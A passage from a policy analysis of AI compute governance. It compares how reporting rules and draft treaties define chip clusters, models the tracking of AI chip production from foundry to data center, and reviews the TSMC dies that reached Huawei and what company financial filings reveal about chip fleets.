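Even without a published rating for its chips, Alibaba's planned cluster of 500,000 chips would pass the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Each chip would need to perform only 200 trillion operations per second, a fifth of an H100's 16-bit speed, and an accelerator meant to train leading models is surely faster than that.

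The single-data-center condition is a bigger weakness. Under the order, Google would have reported a million-chip cluster as several separate ones, and the reports would not have shown that they could work together. A company with twenty sites, each at half the threshold speed, would have had nothing to report, although together the sites would have had ten times the threshold speed. The order also didn't define "datacenter", so somebody would have had to decide whether a campus with many buildings, such as Amazon's Project Rainier, was one data center or thirty.

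The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), dropped the single-site condition and raised the minimum link speed to 300 Gbit/s. But it still required "data center networking" between the machines, and a company could have argued that a line between two cities didn't qualify. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. It would have asked them every quarter about clusters they had or planned to acquire within six months.

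Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites the order as evidence that governments can run this kind of reporting. The department sent a mandatory survey to AI developers in January 2024, which partly supports this view. But Ansari also notes that the companies supplied the figures themselves, and no regulator had an independent technical way to check them.

Draft international agreements set much lower thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits on processing speed in two of them. Miotti and colleagues would start regulating at 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly 100 H100s at 16-bit precision, and forbid anything above 10^19, roughly 10,000 H100s. Aguirre's two limits are each ten times higher, at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 1,000 and 100,000 H100s.

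Scher and colleagues set the lowest threshold and give the most detailed definition. They define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips that has more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s and meets at least one of three conditions: the chips are in the same place, the links between their host machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or the chips are networked to work on the same task. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. All covered clusters would have to be in declared, monitored facilities.

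Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s because that many would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the approval requirement starts, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban starts. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would cross the threshold by accident. They picked 25 Gbit/s because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. The memory condition helps with secretive chip makers. Six of Alibaba's V900s have more memory than 16 H100s, so they would need monitoring whatever their speed.

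The table applies these definitions to single systems from three companies, using the speeds and precisions that are most readily available.

| System | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Order 14110 | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 UltraServer, 64 chips | 8 × 10^16 (8-bit) | no report | monitored | unregulated | unregulated |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 3 × 10^17 (16-bit) | no report | monitored | regulated | unregulated |
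| Huawei Atlas 950, 8,192 chips | 8 × 10^18 (8-bit) | no report | monitored | regulated | regulated |
| Google TPU 8t pod, 9,600 chips | 1.2 × 10^20 (probably 4-bit) | reported | monitored | banned | banned |

The results for the two largest systems depend on the arithmetic precision used to rate them. The Atlas 950 is about twice as fast when rated in 4-bit arithmetic, and would then be banned under the limits of Miotti and colleagues. The TPU pod would probably escape both the old US reporting requirement and Aguirre's ban if it were rated in 8-bit. Amazon's UltraServer looks harmless under three of the four definitions, but Project Rainier contains several thousand of them.

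A low threshold avoids most of this trouble, since every serious system exceeds it, but it also covers university laboratories and small companies. Scher and colleagues consider phasing it in, starting with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, then those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but a dishonest government could use the delay to move chips into smaller buildings.

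### Training across distant sites

The single-site condition is a problem because one training run can span several sites. In 2023, Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models on TPU v4 pods in several data centers, according to its technical report on the models. The pods exchanged corrections at every step over Google's own network. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, so that they could share training jobs.

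The million-chip figure for the TPU 8t is the number of chips the network and software support, not the size of a completed run, and Google, as the seller, has an interest in quoting a large number. Still, Google had trained models across multiple sites years earlier, so a verifier would be unwise to rule out its doing so now with more chips.

Distance alone adds little delay to a large training run. A signal in optical fiber covers 1,000 kilometers in about 5 milliseconds, while a training step can take many seconds. The amount of data is the harder problem. If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each correction takes two bytes, one full set of corrections is 16 trillion bits. A 100 Gbit/s line needs 160 seconds to carry it, which is too long if each step takes 20 seconds. A 10 Tbit/s line needs 1.6 seconds, so a company that can afford such lines can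 train across sites with little loss of speed.

A company without them can exchange corrections less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With eight groups, DiLoCo cut communication 500-fold and produced a model as good as one trained in the ordinary way. If that held for the trillion-parameter model above, the sites would exchange data about once every three hours, and the line would carry 1.6 Gbit/s on average, far below the 25 Gbit/s in the draft by Scher and colleagues. But the original experiments used models thousands of times smaller, so model quality could suffer more at full scale.

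Public experiments have gone somewhat beyond that. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 14 eight-chip servers, spread over three continents and connected by the internet. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual estimate (six operations per parameter for each of a trillion words or word fragments). Scher and colleagues would require approval for a run of that size. Yet an eight-chip server in a building of its own falls below their 16-chip threshold, and its internet connection may fall below their 25 Gbit/s threshold. Only their third condition, that the chips are networked to work on the same task, would make such servers one cluster, and an inspector would already have to know about the task to apply it.

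For now, training the largest models at a few big sites is simpler and faster, but an agreement would change companies' incentives. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government trying to evade a limit would spread training across many scattered sites, even if nobody had trained that way before. Inspectors could still use a location-based rule to decide where to go, but it can't limit the size of a training run.

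### Four ways to draw the boundary

A rule based on link speed follows the way engineers build clusters. It covers buildings that share a fast network but misses sites that exchange data rarely. If the limit applies to each cable, a company can connect two machines with ten 90 Gbit/s cables and stay under a limit of 100 Gbit/s. Scher and colleagues prevent this by adding up all the links between two machines. But adding up the links between two sites makes the rule too broad. Any large cloud company has more than 100 Gbit/s between its data centers, so a transitive rule, which also groups machines connected through other machines, would count the company's entire network as one cluster, including web servers, storage and customers' machines.

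An inspector can check part of this from the outside. The fibers leaving a building pass through a few entry points, and the plug-in devices at their ends have a known maximum speed. Counting these devices gives an upper limit on the traffic without requiring the company to reveal how it arranges the network inside. Unused fiber needs attention too, because a technician can put it into service by adding equipment at both ends.

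The easiest rule to check treats chips as one cluster if they share a building or power supply. An inspector can see walls, substations and meters without access to the network equipment, and satellite images show many of them too. The rule's main defect is that it misses training across sites. It also groups unrelated chips, such as those of two rival companies that rent halls in the same building. The building and power supply tests can also give different results, since several buildings may share a substation and one building may have two.

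Companies' own descriptions of location won't settle such cases. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud Makes Its M890 AI Supernode Available in China* (2026) gives the city of Ulanqab as the first "region" for Alibaba's rented supernodes, but cloud companies use "region" for an area that can contain several data centers.

**Shared scheduling software.** A scheduler is the program that decides which machines run which job. Google Cloud says its Pathways software, used with Google's programming tool JAX, can run one training job on more than a million TPUs. A rule that treated all chips under one scheduler as a cluster would therefore include the distant sites that the first two rules miss. It would also include chips that serve search or advertising if the same scheduler manages them.

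The rule is easy to evade. A company could run a separate scheduler at each site and pass corrections between sites by ordinary file transfer. It could also merge or divide its clusters overnight with a software update. Alibaba has published the software behind its Zhenwu chips. Reading it would help an inspector understand what the software can do, but not how Alibaba has set it up.

One test of whether two sites can form a cluster reveals little about the network. The inspector picks a few racks at each site and asks the company to run a small training job on all of them at once. If the job works, the sites can form a cluster. If it fails, the inspector has learned nothing, because the company could have made it fail on purpose.

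**Total company fleet.** Under the last rule, every accelerator that a company controls belongs to one cluster. Rearranging cables, buildings or software doesn't change the result. The inspector needs the chip registry and the company's ownership records, but no network information. The rule doesn't cover a developer that combines chips from Google and Amazon, so users also have to declare their runs. A company could also put some chips in a subsidiary or a joint venture, so the rule needs a definition of control.

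Under this definition, a chip that answers search queries in Finland counts toward the same cluster as one that trains Gemini in Iowa. That does no harm if companies only have to report their clusters, because the companies affected are few and large. But the definition makes no sense if the agreement bans clusters above a certain speed. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 had a combined 16-bit speed of about 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, fifty times Aguirre's upper limit, so Google would have been in violation as soon as the limit took effect, even if it trained nothing.

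The fleet rule seems the best starting point for in-house chips, because one company can change the machines, the network and the scheduler. Buildings can then serve as the unit for inspection. A company that wants a group of chips treated separately should have to show that the group can't take part in a larger run.

One way to show this is to restrict the group's outside connection. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Sending a million words or word fragments per second, at four bytes each, takes only 32 Mbit/s. At that speed, one set of corrections for the trillion-parameter model would take almost six days to leave the group. An inspector could confirm the limit by examining a single connection.

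The restriction is weaker for small models. Corrections for a model with 10 billion parameters could be sent over the same connection about every 83 minutes, which is often enough for a method like DiLoCo. Chips that produce video would need a faster connection, which would leave more room for cheating. Companies would also lose flexibility. Google, for example, could no longer move the restricted chips from serving users to training whenever it wanted. Most companies would probably restrict only the chips they never meant to use for training.

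### Firm A's clusters

Suppose Firm A has five sites, each with five buildings of 40,000 chips. At each site, one substation supplies all five buildings. Links of 400 Gbit/s connect the machines within a site, including those in different buildings. A 10 Tbit/s line joins each site to the next. One scheduler manages the first three sites and another manages the other two.

The table shows how many clusters Firm A has under each rule and how many of those reach 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the threshold in the old US order.

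| Rule | Clusters | Chips in each | Clusters at or above 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link over 100 Gbit/s, capacity between sites divided among the machines | 5 | 200,000 | 5 |
| Link over 100 Gbit/s, capacity between sites taken as a whole | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Shared building | 25 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Shared power supply | 5 | 200,000 | 5 |
| Shared scheduler | 2 | 600,000 and 400,000 | 2 |
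| Total company fleet | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The two link-speed results differ because a 10 Tbit/s line is a hundred times faster than the limit in total, but provides only 50 Mbit/s per chip when 200,000 chips share it. With a threshold of 16 H100s, every cluster in the table would count, and the rules would differ only in how they group the same million chips.

Under Aguirre's limits, whether Firm A was breaking the law would depend on how a cluster is defined. If each building counted as one cluster, the firm would have 25 clusters of 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which would be regulated but allowed. If each site counted as one cluster, it would have five clusters of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which would all be banned.

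The building rule combined with the old US threshold gives the worst result, because Firm A would have no cluster to report. Yet the lines between its sites can carry a full set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model in under two seconds, so Firm A could train one model across all 25 buildings and reach 10^27 FLOP in about a month. A single building would need about two years. A sound declaration would therefore list one cluster with 25 addresses and give the capacity of every line leaving each site.

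## Counting chips as they are made

Firm A keeps every chip it orders, so there are no customer invoices to check against its claim that it has a million chips. But it doesn't own a factory, so it pays a foundry for silicon, memory makers for memory and a packager for assembly. These contractors all count what they deliver because they bill for it. A verifier can start the chip registry from their production records, then compare the registry with what Firm A says it has installed.

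*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that chip factories report their output to a central body. Inspectors would compare the reports with the factories' logs, customs papers and deployment data, partly through surprise audits. The proposal also relies on sales records, which don't exist for chips a company keeps for its own use, so for an in-house fleet the other records have to be more accurate.

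### From wafer to rack

A foundry prints each chip design with a separate set of masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. The printing machines' logs therefore show how many wafers the foundry made with Firm A's masks, even if the same machines also print phone chips.

The number of dies on a wafer follows from geometry. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, a common approximation is:

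π × d² / (4 × S) − π × d / √(2 × S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, according to Epoch AI, and a 12-inch wafer fits about 80 dies of that size. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and a wafer fits about 143 of those dies.

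Some of the dies will be faulty, and the share that pass their tests is called the yield. Yield falls as dies get bigger, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−S × D), where S is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With one defect per ten square centimeters, 51 percent of the larger dies would work and 67 percent of the smaller ones. One wafer would then supply about 20 of the older packages or 48 of the newer ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the die to improve yield. An inspector who knew the number of wafers but assumed the old die size would miss more than half of the new chips. Measuring the dies in a sample chip would prevent this error.

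Suppose each Firm A accelerator has one of the larger dies and six memory stacks, half of the dies work, and the foundry has made 27,000 wafers for the firm.

| Step | Who reports it | Firm A's figure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | Foundry | 27,000 | Logs of the printing machines |
| Good dies | Foundry | 1,080,000 | Wafers × 80 × yield |
| Memory stacks received | Memory makers and packager | 6,480,000 | Six for every package |
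| Packages completed | Packager | 1,080,000 | Good dies used |
| Packages passing the final test | Packager or test company | 1,030,000 | Packages completed, minus 50,000 rejects |
| Packages shipped | Packager | 1,030,000 | The server assembler's receipts |
| Chips installed | Firm A | 1,000,000 | Packages shipped, minus scrap |

Comparing two figures is most useful when they come from companies that have no reason to help each other. TSMC often makes both the dies and the packages, so it could alter both counts, but the memory makers are separate firms. If the packager built 10,000 accelerators without reporting them, it would need another 60,000 stacks of memory, and the memory maker's deliveries would no longer match the packager's reported output.

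The registry entry can begin at the final test. Chip makers commonly store an identity in each die that records its wafer and its position on that wafer. If the packager links those identities to the serial number on the package, an inspector can pick any chip in a Firm A data center and trace it to a wafer in the foundry's log. A chip that can't be traced to a wafer in the log came from unreported production.

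### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors face a similar task with plutonium, which passes through several plants and changes form along the way. For each plant and period they draw up a material balance:

unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Firm A started with no chips. Its packager shipped 1,030,000 good ones, the firm recorded 20,000 as scrapped, and it declares 1,000,000:

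0 + 1,030,000 − 20,000 − 1,000,000 = 10,000

These 10,000 chips are 1 percent of the fleet, but at 40 percent of peak speed they could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is 30 times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues and three times the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The chips would take almost eight years to reach the 10^27 FLOP limits proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, but within a month they would pass the level at which both proposals require a license.

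Whether the gap is evidence of cheating depends on how accurately each term was measured. Plutonium in solution has to be sampled and weighed, which always introduces some error. A large reprocessing plant can handle eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 percent error in that total is 80 kilograms, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so a plant of that size could lose enough for several bombs without the balance showing it.

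Chips are easier to account for because they are separate objects. But records still contain mistakes, such as a pallet scanned twice or a rack entered under the wrong model. Suppose that the shipping count and the installed count each have a typical error of 0.1 percent, independent of each other. The two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1,030² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,400 chips

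The gap of 10,000 chips is seven times the combined error, far too large for chance. If the typical error is 0.5 percent instead, the combined error is about 7,200 chips, and the same gap could easily come from bad bookkeeping. A verifier who raised the alarm only for gaps of at least three times the combined error would ignore it.

A company that knows the alarm level also knows how many chips it can take. With errors of 0.1 percent, an alarm level of three times the combined error is about 4,300 chips. Firm A could divert 4,000, probably without setting off an alarm, and still pass 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Comparing totals is therefore not enough under the lower training limits, even if the counting is careful. The verifier needs serial numbers from both the packager and the data centers. The registry then lists exactly which 10,000 packages left the packager and never arrived, so no statistics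 are needed.

The list also makes innocent explanations easy to check. If Firm A built up its fleet over a year, it received about 20,000 chips a week, so 10,000 chips are three or four days of deliveries. They may be on trucks or in the assembler's warehouse. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by taking inventory as of a fixed moment. Firm A and its assembler could do the same, counting chips in transit as the sender's.

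A firm also needs to prove its scrap figure with the destruction certificates that Scher and colleagues require. If Firm A had certificates for only 5,000 of its 20,000 scrapped chips, the unexplained difference would rise to 25,000.

### Treaty terms for production

Under Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would begin with the manufacture of the processor dies and memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until each chip is in a declared facility. The article applies to transfers as well as sales, so it would cover a TPU that goes from TSMC to one of Google's own data centers without Google selling it to anyone. A factory that can't be monitored would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body approves its arrangements.

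Parties could normally transfer chips to each other, though the technical body would track the transfers. The executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would have to approve each transfer of chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because a chip lasts a few years, while a factory can keep producing after its government leaves the agreement. For the same reason, the council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

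The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written. Its main precedent is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Under that treaty, inspectors could stand at the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, weigh vehicles large enough to hold a missile and x-ray some of them. Gate checks would work much less well for chips. A standard carrier box, which one person can carry, holds 25 wafers, or 1,000 good dies at Firm A's yield. Ten boxes would hold enough dies for Firm A's entire gap. Inspectors would therefore need the foundry's internal records as well as a post at the gate. Scher and Thiergart suggest inventory audits, cameras, employee interviews and documents that record each transfer of components between firms.

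This is more practical than it sounds because so few companies and plants make AI chips. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most AI chips used versions of TSMC's 5-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants could run. There are also few memory makers and advanced packaging lines, so a modest number of permanent inspection teams could cover most of the world's output. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking failed, governments could instead halt production at a handful of sites. They also consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Of the eight proposals they review, six include some form of production tracking, but only three include factory inspections.

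Scher and colleagues expect little disruption to other products because AI chips are easy to recognize by their large memory and matrix-multiplication circuits. This is true of finished packages, but dies at the foundry don't have their memory attached yet. An inspector there needs to see part of the design to tell an AI die from another large die.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC has already supplied a large in-house chip program without knowing it. In 2023 and 2024, it made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer allied with the cryptocurrency mining machine supplier Bitmain. The dies matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910 accelerators. US export rules barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a license because TSMC's factories use American technology. According to *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, Sophgo was a front company for Huawei, and the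 dies left TSMC unpackaged.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that nearly 3 million dies matched Sophgo's design, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. Government officials gave the Center for Strategic and International Studies a lower figure of more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. Together, these would have the computing power of roughly a million H100s, as much as Firm A's entire fleet.

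TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, discovered this by tracing a die in a Huawei accelerator to TSMC. Nobody had discovered it by counting chips. TSMC stopped the shipments and in October 2024 told the American and Taiwanese authorities that a restricted company might have obtained a customer's chip, but Huawei already had the dies. A year later TechInsights took apart several Ascend 910Cs and again found dies from TSMC, along with older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

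The United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025, Verdict reported. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay more than $1 billion, since penalties can reach twice the value of the illegal sales. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for sending Huawei hard drives worth $1.1 billion (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*). No fine against TSMC has become public. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC lists no penalty and says it is still cooperating with the authorities' requests for information.

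Heim told Reuters that TSMC should not have made the chip for a company based in China because the design was plainly meant for AI, according to the Taipei Times (2025). TSMC writes in its annual report that export limits often depend on a chip's performance, which a foundry may be unable to verify for itself, and that a foundry sees little of what happens to a chip after delivery. TSMC could have been more suspicious of the design, but a cleverer front company would have supplied a more convincing story.

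Under a material balance, Sophgo would have had to account for its dies whether or not anyone suspected it. TSMC would have reported each batch it shipped to Sophgo, and Sophgo would have had to show the same number of dies in packages, in stock or certified as scrap. Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks between foundry and sale. On that assumption, the first batches would have been overdue within about three months, when TSMC had yet to make most of the order. If TSMC had been required to withhold new wafers until Sophgo accounted for the old ones, Huawei might have received only a small fraction of the total. Sophgo could have forged packaging records, but it would then have needed a packager willing to be inspected even though the accelerators weren't there.

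Memory deliveries were a second warning. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. That is close to the 1.45 million packages the TSMC dies could fill, though the match may be partly luck, because some of the memory could go with dies from other sources. Still, under an agreement, a verifier who saw 13 million stacks enter a country would expect its government to declare well over a million accelerators.

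The United States has since tried to close the gap with documentation requirements. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced chip needs an export license unless they can show otherwise. After BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce a related rule, it became unclear whether foundries could again ship unpackaged dies to unvetted designers outside China. In August 2026 the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, published a letter asking BIS to clarify this.

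BIS tightened the controls again in November 2026. According to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, foundries can no longer rely on a customer's specifications to judge how powerful a design is. Park (2026), in a Korean report for iNews24, explains that the new rule also restricts an exemption for chips checked by an independent packaging or testing firm. Some Chinese companies had been able to get chips without a license if such a firm confirmed that the controls didn't apply. TSMC then halted some Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below until the customers get licenses, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

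These measures are export controls, so they restrict who may receive a die but don't require anyone to show where it went. They also affect more products than Scher and colleagues expect a production count to. Park reports that the November rule could delay phone chips, because makers can no longer avoid the license requirement by showing that a chip isn't meant for AI. A registry could let phone chips through without delay, with the records checked afterwards.

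### Hidden yields, stockpiles and outside contractors

Foundries keep their yields secret because a rival or a customer could use them to work out costs. Firm A's 27,000 wafers had room for 2,160,000 dies, so one percentage point of yield is 21,600 dies, more than twice the firm's gap. If the foundry reported a yield of 49 percent when the true figure was 50, it could set aside enough dies for 21,600 chips, and the wafer count would still look right.

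An inspector can compare a suspicious yield with yields for other products from the same line, because defects per unit of area should be similar. If 90 percent of the phone chips work and each measures 100 square millimeters, the simple model predicts that about half of Firm A's dies should work. A claimed yield of 35 percent would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove cheating, because a new design can have problems of its own. The foundry could show the yield figures to a few inspectors on its own premises and let them report only whether the totals agree.

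A better remedy is to count the failed dies as well as the good ones, and to destroy the failed ones under supervision. In the simple model, about 750,000 of Firm A's 1,080,000 rejected dies have exactly one defect. Some of those would run at reduced speed with the damaged part switched off, and a slower chip can still train a model. The 50,000 packages that failed the final test also need to be counted and destroyed, partly because they contain 300,000 memory stacks. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme in which companies sent China non-functional chips with high-bandwidth memory attached, when export controls covered the memory itself.

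Unpackaged dies stockpiled before an agreement would be missing from both the register of existing chips and the count of new production until somebody packaged them. Such a stockpile can last a long time. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, largely with TSMC's dies, and they expected its stockpile of dies to last into 2026. They also expected Huawei to have more dies than memory, so it could quickly turn old dies into new accelerators if it received more memory.

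The opening stock should therefore include loose dies and memory as well as finished chips. A verifier could check it by asking foundries and memory makers for records of several years of deliveries and subtracting the chips already in the registry. Advance notice can also give buyers time to stockpile. The United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks that month, more than half of the 13 million total. The draft allows 120 days for the first register, which would leave even more time for such a rush. Governments could limit the problem by counting deliveries from the day they open negotiations.

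Contractors outside the agreement are the hardest to check, because inspectors have no right to enter their plants. The most important case is Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan could hardly join as a state if China is a party. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

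Smaller contractors are easier to replace than TSMC, so governments can bar companies from using any that refuse inspection. Scher and colleagues propose a presumption of denial for any transfer of AI chips to countries outside the agreement. That rule should also cover dies and memory, since a packager abroad could assemble them into chips. American regulators have begun to vet the chip designers who place the orders. BIS (2026) gave them until December 31, 2026 to apply for approved status. Until then, designers with provisional status are subject to quarterly reporting requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

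Vetting would have made it harder for Sophgo to divert dies, but an approved designer can still do so. In-house chips add another intermediary, because the foundry's order may be in Broadcom's or MediaTek's name instead of Google's. Every order should name the company that will operate the chips, and the foundry should keep the wafers on that company's account until the packager confirms their arrival. If Firm A had sent dies to a packager outside the agreement, the foundry's records would show an unexplained gap between shipments and confirmed arrivals before anyone had turned the dies into accelerators.

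## Checking the declaration against company accounts

Firm A pays for every chip it orders, and its accountants record the payments. A verifier can also check the declaration against these records, and a company that falsifies them risks prosecution whether or not it has joined an AI agreement. Companies listed on US stock exchanges publish a small part of these records in an audited annual report and three unaudited quarterly reports. The details stay in internal ledgers, which auditors and tax authorities can already examine. An agreement could give inspectors access to them as well.

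### What the published accounts show

A company's cash flow statement shows its capital spending, the money it paid for long-lived assets such as land, buildings and servers. The balance sheet shows the value of those assets, and a note divides them into classes. The company records each asset at cost and then depreciates it, writing off part of that cost every month over the years it expects to use the asset.

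The table shows the relevant classes for the two companies with the largest in-house fleets in the United States. The figures come from Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report of Google's parent company, and the property note in Amazon's annual report (2026).

| | Alphabet, June 30, 2026 | Amazon, December 31, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment, at cost | about $148 billion | $172 billion |
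| Construction in progress and other assets not yet in service | $123 billion | $72 billion |
| All property and equipment, after depreciation | $321 billion | $357 billion |

Neither company reports AI chips separately from ordinary servers. Alphabet reports $247 billion of "technical infrastructure" as a single figure and states in a footnote that about 60 percent of it is servers and network equipment.

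Capital spending is also hard to convert into a chip count. Alphabet spent $80.6 billion in the first half of 2026 and $51.4 billion in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). In July it expected to spend $195 billion to $205 billion over the whole year, about 60 percent of it on servers (S&P Global, 2026). The server share, roughly $120 billion, would buy ten million of Google's TPUv7 chips at $12,000 each or three million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs at $40,000 each. Google buys both, as well as general-purpose processors and storage, so the budget is consistent with almost any number of accelerators up to ten million.

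Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, but that includes robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). On an earnings call in October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That would be about 570,000 chips in a quarter. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the call, puts Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter at $75.9 billion. That is more than $130,000 for each chip installed, far more than any accelerator costs. If all the chips were Trainium2s, at a cost to Amazon of about $4,000 each, they would account for 3 percent of the spending. If they were all Blackwells, they would account for 30 percent. Jassy's remark is a better guide to the number of chips than the filings, although he didn't say which chips he meant.

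Timing also makes the figures harder to interpret. Alphabet's assets not yet in service grew from $79 billion to $123 billion in six months. These assets can be half-finished buildings or TPUs waiting for power, and Alphabet says that months or years may pass between buying an asset and putting it into service. Capital spending counts only money already paid, so it leaves out the $29 billion of property and equipment that Alphabet had recorded but not yet paid for at the end of June.

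A company may also use data centers it doesn't own. At the end of June, Alphabet had signed leases worth $85 billion, mostly for data centers, that had not yet begun. Three months later the figure was $130.5 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Alphabet has also promised to cover certain payments for other companies' data centers if those companies default, and it may then take over their leases. A verifier should ask for the address of every site covered by these leases and guarantees, since Alphabet could gain control of one without building or buying it.

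Purchase commitments are larger still. Rijo puts Alphabet's at $924 billion at the end of September, up from $811 billion in June. Most of this is for technical infrastructure and goods for resale, but some is for electricity and video rights. Amazon's note on *Commitments and Contingencies* likewise combines equipment with media, energy and software. Commitments are also only promises to buy, and many of the chips they cover don't exist yet.

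Microsoft's and Meta's filings have the same limits. Microsoft's property note groups computer equipment with software, and Meta's groups servers with network equipment. Both companies also use computing capacity that isn't entirely on their books. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some from smaller cloud companies and that outside investors will share ownership of Meta's planned Hyperion data center. This matters less for in-house chips because both companies still rely mainly on Nvidia, whose sales provide another count.

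Depreciation is not a reliable way around these problems, because it depends on how long the company expects its equipment to last as well as how much is in use. Alphabet and Microsoft both raised the assumed life of their servers from four years to six in their 2023 financial years, and Meta chose five and a half in 2025. Amazon went from five years to six in 2024, then back to five for some of its equipment in 2025 because AI technology was changing so fast. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute $1.4 billion of extra depreciation in 2025 to the second change. An outsider who missed that change and still assumed a six-year life could have mistaken the increase for a year's depreciation on another $8.4 billion of servers, enough money for 2.1 million Trainium2 chips.

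No accounting rule requires a company to publish how many chips it has. Investors need to know what the equipment cost and what it earns, while further details would interest competitors. Accounting rules also remove the one transaction that might look like a sale, a transfer between subsidiaries. If one Google subsidiary buys TPUs and sells them to another, Alphabet cancels out the two sides of that sale when it combines their accounts.

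Sales to outsiders are slowly making the accounts more useful. Alphabet recorded its first revenue from selling whole TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026. Its inventory, which now consists mainly of TPU systems for sale and devices such as Pixel phones, grew from $2.4 billion to $10 billion in six months. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud in late 2027, according to 鲍. A verifier could use the prices in such contracts to check what the companies say their own chips cost, although the contracts cover only chips that leave the fleet.

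### The internal fixed-asset register

A fixed-asset register, the company's internal list of the equipment it owns, supports each figure on the balance sheet. A line for one of Firm A's racks might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset number and description | 0048213, accelerator rack, 64 chips |
| Serial number | Number on the rack |
| Supplier and invoice | Server assembler, invoice of February 9, 2026 |
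| Location | Site 2, building 4 |
| Placed in service | March 1, 2026 |
| Cost | $384,000 |
| Assumed life | 6 years |
| Depreciation to November 30, 2026 | $48,000 |
| Remaining book value | $336,000 |

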